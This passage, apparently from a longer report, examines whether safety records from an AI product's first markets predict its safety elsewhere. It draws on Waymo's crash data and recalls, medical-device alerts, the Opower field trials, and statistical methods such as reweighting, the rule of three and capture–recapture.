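The adjustment leaves some differences uncorrected. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the adjustment uses annual average traffic data, so it can't account for the hours when Waymo drives. The allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate, although the true share may vary from city to city. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car might not consider it the right comparison.

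Insurance data show that the age of human drivers' cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars as they enter new areas, cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Waymo took part in this research too, though the claims go through insurers.

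### Freeway construction zones

Waymo also staged its launch by type of road. Its cars kept to ordinary streets for years before it opened freeway trips to the public in late 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of Waymo's 13 operating areas as having freeway driving by November 2026: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

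In May 2026, some Waymo cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In such a recall, the company usually changes the software or restricts where the cars may go, and it keeps the cars.

The problem came back, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In early November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car appeared to try to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November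 and told KQED that the cars were a danger in places "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California. Waymo also recalled what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 cars over the closed lanes. At the end of November, it still had no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways.

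Hundreds of millions of miles of driving on city streets could not have fully revealed this failure. City streets have roadworks too, so driving there may have revealed a general weakness with cones and temporary signs. But they don't have closed ramps or lanes where workers rely on freeway-speed traffic staying out. Freeway driving revealed the failure within about half a year. Neither Waymo nor the DMV could have been surprised by this type of failure in November. It had already led to a recall in June, but the resulting correction did not work.

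None of this changes the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for freeways so that later comparisons can include them. But Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so even a comparison that included freeways would not count them as crashes. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes, which slightly lowers the crash rate.

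The eleven incidents don't give a failure rate for closed lanes, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars approached. Eleven failures in those six weeks would be about one in 900 if the cars met 10,000 closures, or about one in nine if they met 100. Miles driven are a good measure of exposure for crashes in general, but a poor one for situations that a car meets only occasionally.

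Waymo issued a second recall at the same time because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic told them to. Rivers reports that a software update had fixed the problem before Waymo filed the recall. Officers direct traffic by hand in every city, so the problem could have appeared during earlier driving in Phoenix or San Francisco.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

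American drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops and extends its red sign, so that children can cross. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year, including some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars.

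This failure could probably have appeared before Waymo opened to the public in these two cities that year. Phoenix and Los Angeles also have school buses, and Waymo had been driving in Phoenix without human drivers for five years, so its cars had almost certainly met stopped buses there.

The problem may have become known in Austin because a later version of the software handled buses worse than earlier ones, or because cars had passed buses in the older cities without anyone recording it. Austin's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally, and the district reviews the footage. In a city without such cameras, a child or a bus driver might see the car go by, but a regulator would have no footage to request. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right. If it is the second, the failure already existed in the older cities, and Austin had a better way of recording it.

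The federal order does not require companies to report an illegal pass that hits nobody, because it is not a crash. The high recorded share for driverless cars therefore applies only to collisions. How much dangerous behaviour gets recorded when there is no collision depends on bystanders, local cameras and the company's own logs, much as it does for chatbots.

### What a low crash rate says about the next city

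Waymo's comparison leaves out a city while it is still new. By March 2025 the company had driven some miles in Atlanta without a driver, but it excluded them because there were too few for a reliable comparison. Atlanta first appeared in June 2026, when Waymo (2026) published an analysis of miles driven through the end of March. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it means that the headline figure doesn't cover the first months in a new place, when unfamiliar conditions are most likely to cause trouble. At least eight of Waymo's current areas are still missing from the comparison.

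Small numbers remain a problem after a city enters the comparison. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it has had none there. At the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance (e^(−1.9)) of having none, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over Waymo's distance, so its zero there is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough anywhere to detect a difference.

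Ordinary injury crashes are common enough to test how well one city's results predict another's. If Phoenix were the only city with data, one forecast for another city might assume the same percentage reduction in crashes, while a second might assume the same number of crashes per mile.

| Area | Actual rate | Forecast from Phoenix's 71% reduction | Forecast from Phoenix's crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
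| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.67 | 1.94 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 1.86 | 0.56 |

Waymo's crash rate carried over better than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers in three of the four cities. Its crash rate varies by a factor of 1.7 across the five areas, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4. Much of the difference between a 65% reduction in Los Angeles and a 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from differences in the human drivers or in how completely local police record injuries. Airbag crash counts depend less on whether anyone reports a minor injury, and they show a narrower range of reductions, from 77% to 92%.

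This is fairly good evidence that a company with Waymo's record would have a low rate of injury crashes on ordinary streets in another large, warm American city. It is not a true forecast, because the Phoenix figures include recent miles driven with newer software, and five areas is a small sample. Nor does it justify promising that city an 82% reduction, because the reduction depends on how often local human drivers crash. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Waymo's finding that human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston, so the same car, driving the same way, could show a much larger reduction in Memphis than in Boston.

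Boston also has snow, and the existing miles are of very little help in estimating how safely the cars would drive in it. Weighting the cells in Phoenix or Los Angeles differently cannot produce a rate for roads where snow covers the lane markings, and neither could another 271 million miles in the same five areas. The evidence would have to come from test tracks, simulation and supervised winter driving before driverless cars carry passengers in such a city.

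## What do medical devices and field trials show about evidence from the first sites?

Waymo's crash record covers one company in five warm areas. Medical devices and field trials allow a broader test of how useful early evidence is, because researchers have followed hundreds of new devices across two markets and measured one energy-saving programme at 111 sites. Devices that entered the easier market first had more recorded safety problems than other devices. The energy programme did better at its early sites than at later ones. The reasons the early sites came first explain most of the apparent contradiction between these results.

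### New medical devices in Europe and the United States

Between 2005 and 2010, many high-risk medical devices were easier to launch in Europe than in the United States. NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* explains that a company could sell a device in the EU if the device performed as intended and was likely to be safe, and that only some high-risk devices needed clinical testing. In the United States, a company first had to show in clinical trials that a high-risk device was reasonably safe and effective.

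Many devices therefore reached European patients sooner. Among devices that entered both markets, the median US delay was one month for those on a lighter American route and 36 months for those that needed a full new application, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found delays of three to seven years for a small group of heart and blood vessel devices in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*.

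*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) tracked safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new devices approved in the EU, most of them for the heart and blood vessels. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. One alert concerned a heart-assist system that shut down without warning, according to TechNewsLit.

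These percentages do not account for how long each device had been on sale or what kind of device it was. The researchers therefore also estimated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups of devices get their first alert. The ratio was 2.9, meaning that among devices of the same age with no alert so far, those approved first in the EU were about that many times as likely to get one in the next month as those approved first in the United States. The comparison was between devices similar in medical field, regulatory route, time and company size.

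A hazard ratio of 2.9 doesn't mean that 2.9 times as many devices end up with an alert. If a share *p* of the US-first devices have had an alert by a certain age, the share among similar EU-first devices is:

**1 − (1 − p)^2.9**

If *p* is 10%, for example, the result is 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 1.4 to 6.2, which gives a result between 14% and 48%. The study is good evidence that the EU-first devices had more recorded problems, but much weaker evidence of how many more.

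### Why did the EU-first devices have more alerts?

Weaker testing before launch is the obvious explanation. A trial that the FDA (the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices in the United States) required could expose a fault before the device went on sale there, while in Europe the same fault might appear only after patients had received the device. It is hard to check how thorough the testing was, because companies had published main trial results for only 37 of the 75 devices that the researchers classed as major innovations. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an e-mail reply in which one of the private bodies that certify devices in Europe said it was working on behalf of the manufacturer and saw the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

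Hwang and colleagues stress that products "introduced earlier in their development cycle" are more likely to cause harm. A device that reaches Europe three years before the United States is three years less mature when European patients first get it. Immaturity is hard to separate from weaker testing, because lighter rules let a company sell an early version. Comparing devices with a one-month gap between the two launches to devices with a three-year gap would help distinguish the two causes. If immaturity were the main cause, the one-month group should show little excess harm.

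Differences in recording are a less convincing explanation. The team searched public records in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and these records were changing fast. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, cites a count of manufacturers' safety notices in the UK that rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of that rise must come from more notices per problem or more devices in use. But all 309 devices had European approval, so the rise affected both groups. A device sold only in Europe also could not be recalled in the United States, which would tend to hide problems in the EU-first group. Finally, the excess was larger, at 4.6 times, for recalls alone, which probably depend less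 on reporting habits than minor notices do.

How the sample was drawn could matter more. It includes only devices approved in Europe, so it leaves out any device that launched in the United States, failed there and never reached Europe. But the EU-first group includes 103 devices that had not obtained American approval, and some companies may have given up on the United States because of trouble in Europe. The statistical model had a separate term for devices approved only in the EU, which partly addresses this problem, but it can't account for American failures that were never in the sample.

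Europe's lighter rules remain the best explanation, whether through weaker testing, less mature products or both. Heavier use there is unlikely to be the cause. Hwang told TCTMD that, according to other research, European doctors hardly use a new device until trial results appear.

The EU has since changed those rules. Its Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires more clinical evidence, so the figures from 2005 to 2010 can't be used to estimate the risk of a device that enters Europe today. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules again by relaxing the classification of some devices, dropping the fixed five-year recertification cycle and creating faster routes for breakthrough products, as Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal,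 according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would leave safety gaps because it means fewer independent checks. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a financial interest in keeping them.

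### An energy-saving letter at 111 sites

The American company Opower helped electricity suppliers send customers letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for using less. At each site, households were randomly assigned to receive the letters or not, so the difference in electricity use between the two groups reliably measures the letters' effect there. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers, to test how well results from the first ten sites predicted results at the others.

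This should have been a favourable case. The first ten sites were spread across the country and had about 508,000 households. The letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. Allcott also had detailed data on the early households, including their electricity use relative to their neighbours, their type of heating and whether they had a pool, and he used it to adjust the forecast in two ways. The linear method estimated how savings varied with these characteristics and adjusted the forecast to fit the average household at the later sites. Reweighting gave some early households more weight than others so that their averages matched those of the later sites.

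| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | about 1.67% |
| Forecast for later sites, reweighted | about 1.67% |
| Forecast for later sites, linear | about 1.92% |
| The 101 later sites, measured | 1.26% |

The forecasts were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about one-third and one-half of the true effect, respectively. For a national programme, Allcott estimates the error at $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year. Reweighting did not improve on the plain average of the first ten sites, and the linear adjustment was worse. The linear method raised its forecast because more of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the early sites. But actual savings fell, for reasons that the household data did not capture. Predictions and results were not correlated across individual sites.

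Allcott found several reasons for the decline:

- Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined earlier, and their customers responded more strongly.
- Many suppliers began with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and extended the letters to other customers later.
- Suppliers owned by investors tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted their supplier less.

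Starting with heavy users was deliberate and sensible, but most of the selection between suppliers was not meant to find the best results. Neither Opower nor its first clients knew much about where the letters would work best. Large suppliers were more likely to join, even though the estimates suggest that their customers responded less, possibly because people in cities are less likely to know their neighbours. The supplier characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

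Even a forecast from several dozen early sites would have been too optimistic, because the 46 sites that started after January 2012 saved only 1.05% on average. When Allcott drew sites at random from the 111 instead of taking them in the order they started, even a fairly small number predicted the overall average better. Adjusting for suppliers' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. An AI provider that launches in one or two countries has far fewer than that, and it doesn't choose them at random.

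### The reason a site came first

The two studies make different comparisons. Hwang and colleagues compared different devices according to where each was approved first. They did not measure whether the same device failed more often in Germany than in Ohio, so their study is evidence about which products enter an easy market first. Allcott compared one energy programme across places and measured a benefit rather than a harm. That study is evidence about which people and organisations volunteer first.

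The direction of the bias depends on why a site came first. Carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, is a medical example of the bias in Allcott's study. Two large trials in the 1990s admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well and use of the operation nearly doubled, but Allcott cites research finding that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials. The bias ran in the opposite direction for Google's eye-screening system, which was placed in Thai clinics because they lacked specialists. The clinics were also busy, and those conditions made the system reject many photographs.

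| Why the place came first | Example | Likely bias in the early results |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter entry rules | Devices in the EU, 2005–2010 | Too bad, if the product improves before it moves on |
| Keen customers | Energy letters in environmentalist areas | Too good |
| Most to gain | Heavy electricity users | Too good |
| Skilled staff | Hospitals in the artery trials | Too good |
| Shortage of specialists | Eye screening in Thailand | Too bad for well-staffed clinics |
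| Easy conditions | Driverless cars in Phoenix | Probably too good |

An early record can be skewed in several ways at once. OpenAI first offered its personal agents, dots, to Pro subscribers outside Europe. People who pay for the most expensive plan probably know more about the mistakes AI makes and may check its work more carefully, which would make the early record look too good. But they may also connect more accounts and give an agent harder tasks, which would make it look too bad. The early American record also leaves out failures that depend on European conditions, though if OpenAI fixed faults during the 64 days before European consumers got access, it overstates how often Europeans will meet those faults. The launch order alone isn't enough to tell whether the early record is too good or too bad overall.

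### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices are more like chatbots than heart pumps are, and several recent studies have examined their records. Nearly all of these devices enter the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a new test on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies had recalled 60 of 950 such devices, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. That figure could be too high, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The paper's estimates that adjust for this are that companies recall 3.4% of devices within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two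 fifths of the devices recalled within five years have their first recall in year one. A country that adopts a device a year late would avoid some of these early problems, provided that the company has corrected them by then.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a reported clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. The difference was smaller and very uncertain after accounting for other characteristics. Problems with how people used a device had a stronger link to recalls, although that estimate was also imprecise. A device can work as designed and still fail when people use it differently from its designers, as with the eye screening in Thailand.

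Ren and colleagues also combined American reports of adverse events with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. All 903 devices in their study were authorised in the United States.

| Where a problem was on record | Devices | Of these, recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 36 | 6 |
| Europe only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 77 devices with a problem on record, only 16 appeared in both the American reports and the European notices. Someone who read only the American reports would have missed 25 devices, about a third of the total. The two sources differ in who can file, since hospitals and patients can submit American reports but only manufacturers issue the European notices, and some devices may sell mainly in one of the two markets. Even so, the European notices added information that the American reports lacked. Half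 of the recalled devices had no matching report in either source, which suggests that both are far from complete.

The American reports are little help in finding out whether a device fails more in some places than in others. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports and found that none gave the location of the event. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood sugar meter, accounted for 594 of them. The reports come with no data on use, so the count can't show whether these products are worse than others, more widely used, or made by companies that report more diligently. The reporting form also has no good category for a system that performs poorly because its patients differ from those in its training data. "Malfunction" doesn't describe this well, because nothing has broken.

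Public information on where companies tested these devices is also sparse. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 82% of the FDA's summaries for 691 devices did not give the number of test sites. Among the rest, the median was four. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Of those trials, 23 took place only in the United States and 10 were international. Some excluded people who did not speak English, and none reported results by language. The researchers probably missed some trials because they relied on links in FDA summaries, but they would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion that few devices have registered trials.

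Abulibdeh and colleagues write that other countries often treat American clearance as sufficient evidence. They cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and agreed with doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. Doctors in different countries follow different guidelines, so disagreement does not necessarily mean the tool was wrong, but a tool that disagrees with local doctors in most cases is at least poorly suited to them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, also caution that a device validated in one country might perform less well in another.

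### How far does this apply to chatbots and agents?

The lesson about selection applies well to personal agents, because Allcott's explanation does not depend on electricity. First results can mislead wherever eager customers, capable partners or easy conditions determine who goes first. The lesson about immature products applies too, since the first market for an agent gets its earliest version. But there is no reason to expect effects of the same size, with early users of an agent having 2.9 times as many problems as later ones, or a third fewer.

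Chatbots can change more often than medical implants. A hip implant from 2006 is still the same implant in 2012, so its recalls all concern the same device, but a provider can change a chatbot's model or instructions in any week. A failure from the first week may be gone by the time the chatbot reaches Europe, and an update can introduce new failures in every market on the same day. Launching country by country gives early warning of those new failures only if the provider also stages its updates by place.

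The changes also make failures harder to count. When Waymo corrects a safety defect in its cars' software, it files a recall, but a chatbot provider can usually correct a dangerous answer without telling anyone. The medical studies have this gap too. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their figures probably miss some faults in AI devices that companies fixed.

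Chatbots also have no fixed purpose. A device that screens for eye disease has one task and a defined group of patients, so a regulator can define failure and a researcher can count the patients screened. People ask the same chatbot about warfarin, tax returns and a quarrel with a sister. The failure rate could be low across all conversations but high for those about drug interactions, and people in a new market may use the product for things that hardly anyone used it for in the first. Allcott's forecast was wrong even though it covered only one effect of one letter.

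Chatbots also don't usually have an approval date. Hwang and colleagues could measure time from approval because a public decision marked when each device entered a market. A chatbot has separate dates for the model, the product, the subscription plan and each feature. Business Premium customers in Europe had dots two months before European consumers did, so "the European launch" is ambiguous. The studies of AI devices were possible because the FDA publishes a list of those devices. Windecker and colleagues point out that the EU has no such list for medical AI. There is also no official list of which general chatbots and agents are available where.

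Without an approval step, personal agents also lack a safeguard that partly made up for Europe's lighter device rules. If European doctors waited for trial results, they protected patients from some devices that regulators had already let in. Consumers have no doctor between them and a personal agent, and more than 10 million people set up Muse accounts within about six weeks. Rapid adoption exposes more people to an immature product, but it also produces evidence faster than limited use of an implant can. If published, providers' logs would also supply the usage data that Babic and colleagues found missing for medical devices.

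## Can early incident data be reweighted to speak for people not yet served?

Reweighting adjusts early data so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. This can correct for a first market that had too many of one kind of user and too few of another, but it can't produce a failure rate for people who were absent from that market.

Suppose a provider launches an assistant in a country where 95% of uses are in English and 5% are in Spanish, then wants to make a safety claim about a wider population that also uses Swahili. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that every failure becomes an incident.

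| Language | Share of early uses | Share of target uses | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 30% | 10 |
| Spanish | 5% | 30% | 30 |
| Swahili | 0% | 40% | x (unknown) |

The early failure rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30, or 11 per million uses. To reweight, the provider keeps the rate for each language and replaces the early shares with the target shares:

**target rate = 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.4x = 12 + 0.4x**

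Each Spanish use in the early data now counts as six uses (30% divided by 5%), and each English use counts as about a third of one. The weight for Swahili would be 40% divided by zero, which is undefined. Reweighting cannot give x, because the early data contain no Swahili uses.

An analyst can hide this problem by accident. Dropping Swahili and rescaling English and Spanish to 50% each gives 20 failures per million, which is correct for a population that uses only those two languages, in equal amounts. Using that figure for the whole target population means assuming that x is also 20. The tests in which models gave more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English don't support that assumption.

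Even where weights exist, they can make the estimate less precise. In 10 million early uses, the provider would see about 95 failures in English and 15 in Spanish. Fifteen failures are compatible with a true Spanish rate between about 17 and 49 per million. This uncertainty hardly affects the early rate, because Spanish was a small part of it. But Spanish contributes 0.3 times its rate to the target rate, so its contribution could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per million.

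The provider must also know the language of every use and every incident, but public records often omit this information. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of publicly disclosed AI agent failures that does not code the language of the source, the country of the incident or the place of deployment. Anyone reweighting those entries by language or country would have to go back to the original reports.

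### Why expect the same group to fail at the same rate elsewhere?

Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014) traces reweighting to a century-old tradition in demography and illustrates it with a medical trial in Los Angeles. Researchers want to apply the results in New York, where, in the example, people are older on average. They take the treatment's effect in each Los Angeles age group, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results. Waymo uses the same method in its benchmark, weighting human crash rates by where its taxis drive.

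The belief that a 60-year-old in New York will respond like a 60-year-old in Los Angeles needs justification. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, set out the conditions under which such a transfer is valid. One is overlap, which they call "positivity of selection": every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the study. Their example is cancer trials, in which African Americans are widely underrepresented despite a higher risk of many cancers. If a trial included no African Americans, a doctor could not reweight its results to cover the African American patients in her clinic. Reweighting fails for Swahili in the three-language example for the same reason.

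Reweighting also requires each group to have the same failure rate in every place. Degtiar and Rose credit this condition to Stuart and colleagues, who wrote in 2011 that people with the same characteristics and the same treatment must have the same outcomes in the study and in the target population. Here, the assistant must be as likely to fail when used in Spanish in the first market as when used in Spanish anywhere else.

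Meeting one of these two conditions makes the other harder to meet. If the provider groups its data only by language, Spanish speakers overlap well, but Miami and Madrid have different medicines, emergency numbers and health services. Grouping by both language and local medicines makes equal rates more believable, but then the American data contain almost no one in Madrid's group. Adding country as a characteristic doesn't help, because no user in the first market has the value "Spain". Degtiar and Rose make the same point about applying results from one state to another.

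Language is also an awkward characteristic to group by for another reason. In a second version of the Los Angeles example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the researchers never recorded age, only language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. New Yorkers have different proficiency scores. If that is only because they acquire language skills younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The scores could look identical in both cases, so researchers can't choose the right formula without knowing what caused the difference.

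In a chatbot, language partly causes failures and partly stands in for other factors. A model may be worse at Spanish, and that weakness would appear in every country. But perhaps the 30 failures per million arise mainly because many Spanish speakers in the first market ask about medicines they bought abroad, whose brand names the assistant confuses. People in Madrid asking about medicines from their local pharmacy might then have a much lower failure rate, and counting each early Spanish use six times would overestimate the target rate.

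Researchers can sometimes check the condition of equal rates. Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015), in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, did so for a trial of telehealth (remote care) with 3,230 chronically ill adults. They compared the trial's control group with patients outside the trial, matched on 65 characteristics from medical records. Both groups received ordinary care, so a difference in their outcomes would suggest that the trial's participants differed in some way not captured in the records.

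An AI provider could run a similar check with an older product. Europeans could use ordinary ChatGPT while ChatGPT Health was unavailable to them, so OpenAI could have compared how often ordinary ChatGPT failed Irish and American users who asked similar questions in English. A clear difference would be a reason not to apply the American results for ChatGPT Health to Irish users. Equal rates would be encouraging, but ChatGPT Health could still fail in ways that ordinary ChatGPT does not, such as when reading an Irish medical record.

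### What a pilot with no failures can rule out

The provider can learn about x directly only by letting some Swahili speakers use the assistant. Suppose it runs a pilot of 10,000 uses and sees no failures. Setting x to zero would give a target rate of 12. But an assistant that failed 100 times per million uses would still have about a 37% chance of producing that result.

Statisticians deal with this using the rule of three. A provider needs about 3N uses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in N uses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a pilot of n independent uses without a failure, this means:

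**95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / n**

If the true rate were any higher, the pilot would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

| Swahili uses without a failure | Upper bound on x, per million | Upper bound on the target rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 132 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 24 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 16 |

These bounds assume the English and Spanish rates are known exactly. More uses in those languages would make that assumption safer but would not reduce the bound on x.

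The rule is common in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group in a trial. When a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance tells companies to state its frequency using the rule, not to calculate a rate from voluntary reports. The rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Likewise, in the table, a pilot with no failures gives a figure of 132, twelve times the early rate. That figure is roughly the highest rate the pilot has not ruled out, not an estimate of how often the assistant fails.

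The rule also assumes the uses are independent, which they rarely are. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which children received a dental varnish, often more than once, and none had an adverse event related to the trial. A child who tolerates the first application will probably tolerate the fourth, so four applications to one child are weaker evidence of safety than one application to each of four children. Because there were no adverse events, the researchers couldn't estimate how strongly a child's reactions were correlated, so they calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

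The assistant's pilot can be treated the same way. If 500 people use it 20 times each, the standard correction divides the 10,000 uses by 1 + 19 × the correlation between uses by the same person.

| Correlation between one person's uses | Equivalent independent uses | Upper bound on x | Upper bound on the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 300 | 132 |
| 0.5 | about 950 | 3,150 | 1,272 |
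| 1 | 500 | 6,000 | 2,412 |

A correlation of 1 is too pessimistic for most chatbot failures, since the same person asks about different things. It would be about right for a failure that depends on one fixed fact about the user, such as a medicine she takes daily and always mentions.

The calculations so far assume that every failure is recorded as an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If only 20% of Swahili failures are recorded, a pilot of 10,000 uses provides as much information as 2,000 fully observed uses. The bound on x rises to 1,500 and the bound on the target rate to 612. If the English and Spanish figures also included only 20% of failures, the bound on the target rate would be 660.

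The pilot gives Swahili speakers some exposure, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices what goes wrong. Adding another 10,000 uses without improving detection would halve the bound. Keeping the pilot the same size and having Swahili speakers read every conversation could reduce it by up to four fifths.

### Estimating the failures that nobody recorded

The 20% in that calculation was an assumption, but capture–recapture can estimate the recorded share from the records themselves. Ecologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

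With AI failures, two lists of incidents take the place of the two catches. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, the other has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all failures, there must be 200 of them:

**estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200**

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, or 44% of the estimated total of 200, so about 112 failures are on neither list. The estimate is rough because the lists have only 12 incidents in common. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to 191, with an approximate 95% interval from about 120 to 265.

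The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Two lists drawn from the same English-language news violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 failures, but English-language newspapers could have found out about only 100 of them. If both lists are independent samples of those 100, they will have about 24 incidents in common instead of 12. The estimate is then 60 × 40 / 24, or 100, which is correct for the failures that the English-language press could have covered but leaves out all the others. Adding a third list from the same newspapers would not help.

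The two best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, are poor candidates for this method. Mengesha and colleagues think they probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. An analyst who found many incidents in both might conclude that the record was nearly complete, when the incidents overlapped mainly because both databases rely on the same press.

Estimates of killings by American police have had this problem. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared its own count of deaths during arrest with a list kept by the FBI. It estimated that police had killed 7,427 people over eight years, 2,103 of whom were on neither list, and concluded that its programme had captured about half of the killings. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, objected that the lists were probably not independent. In 26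 states, the agency's programme had relied entirely on the media to find killings, and a death prominent enough to make the news was probably also more likely to appear on the FBI's list.

Two lists alone aren't enough to estimate how dependent they are, so Lum and Ball used records of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria. Each country had at least three lists, from which they could estimate how strongly pairs of lists tended to overlap. With similar dependence, the American total would be about 10,000, and the government's programme would have captured only about 35% of it. This correction depends on how comparable American police killings are to mostly wartime deaths, although the results were much the same whichever country they used.

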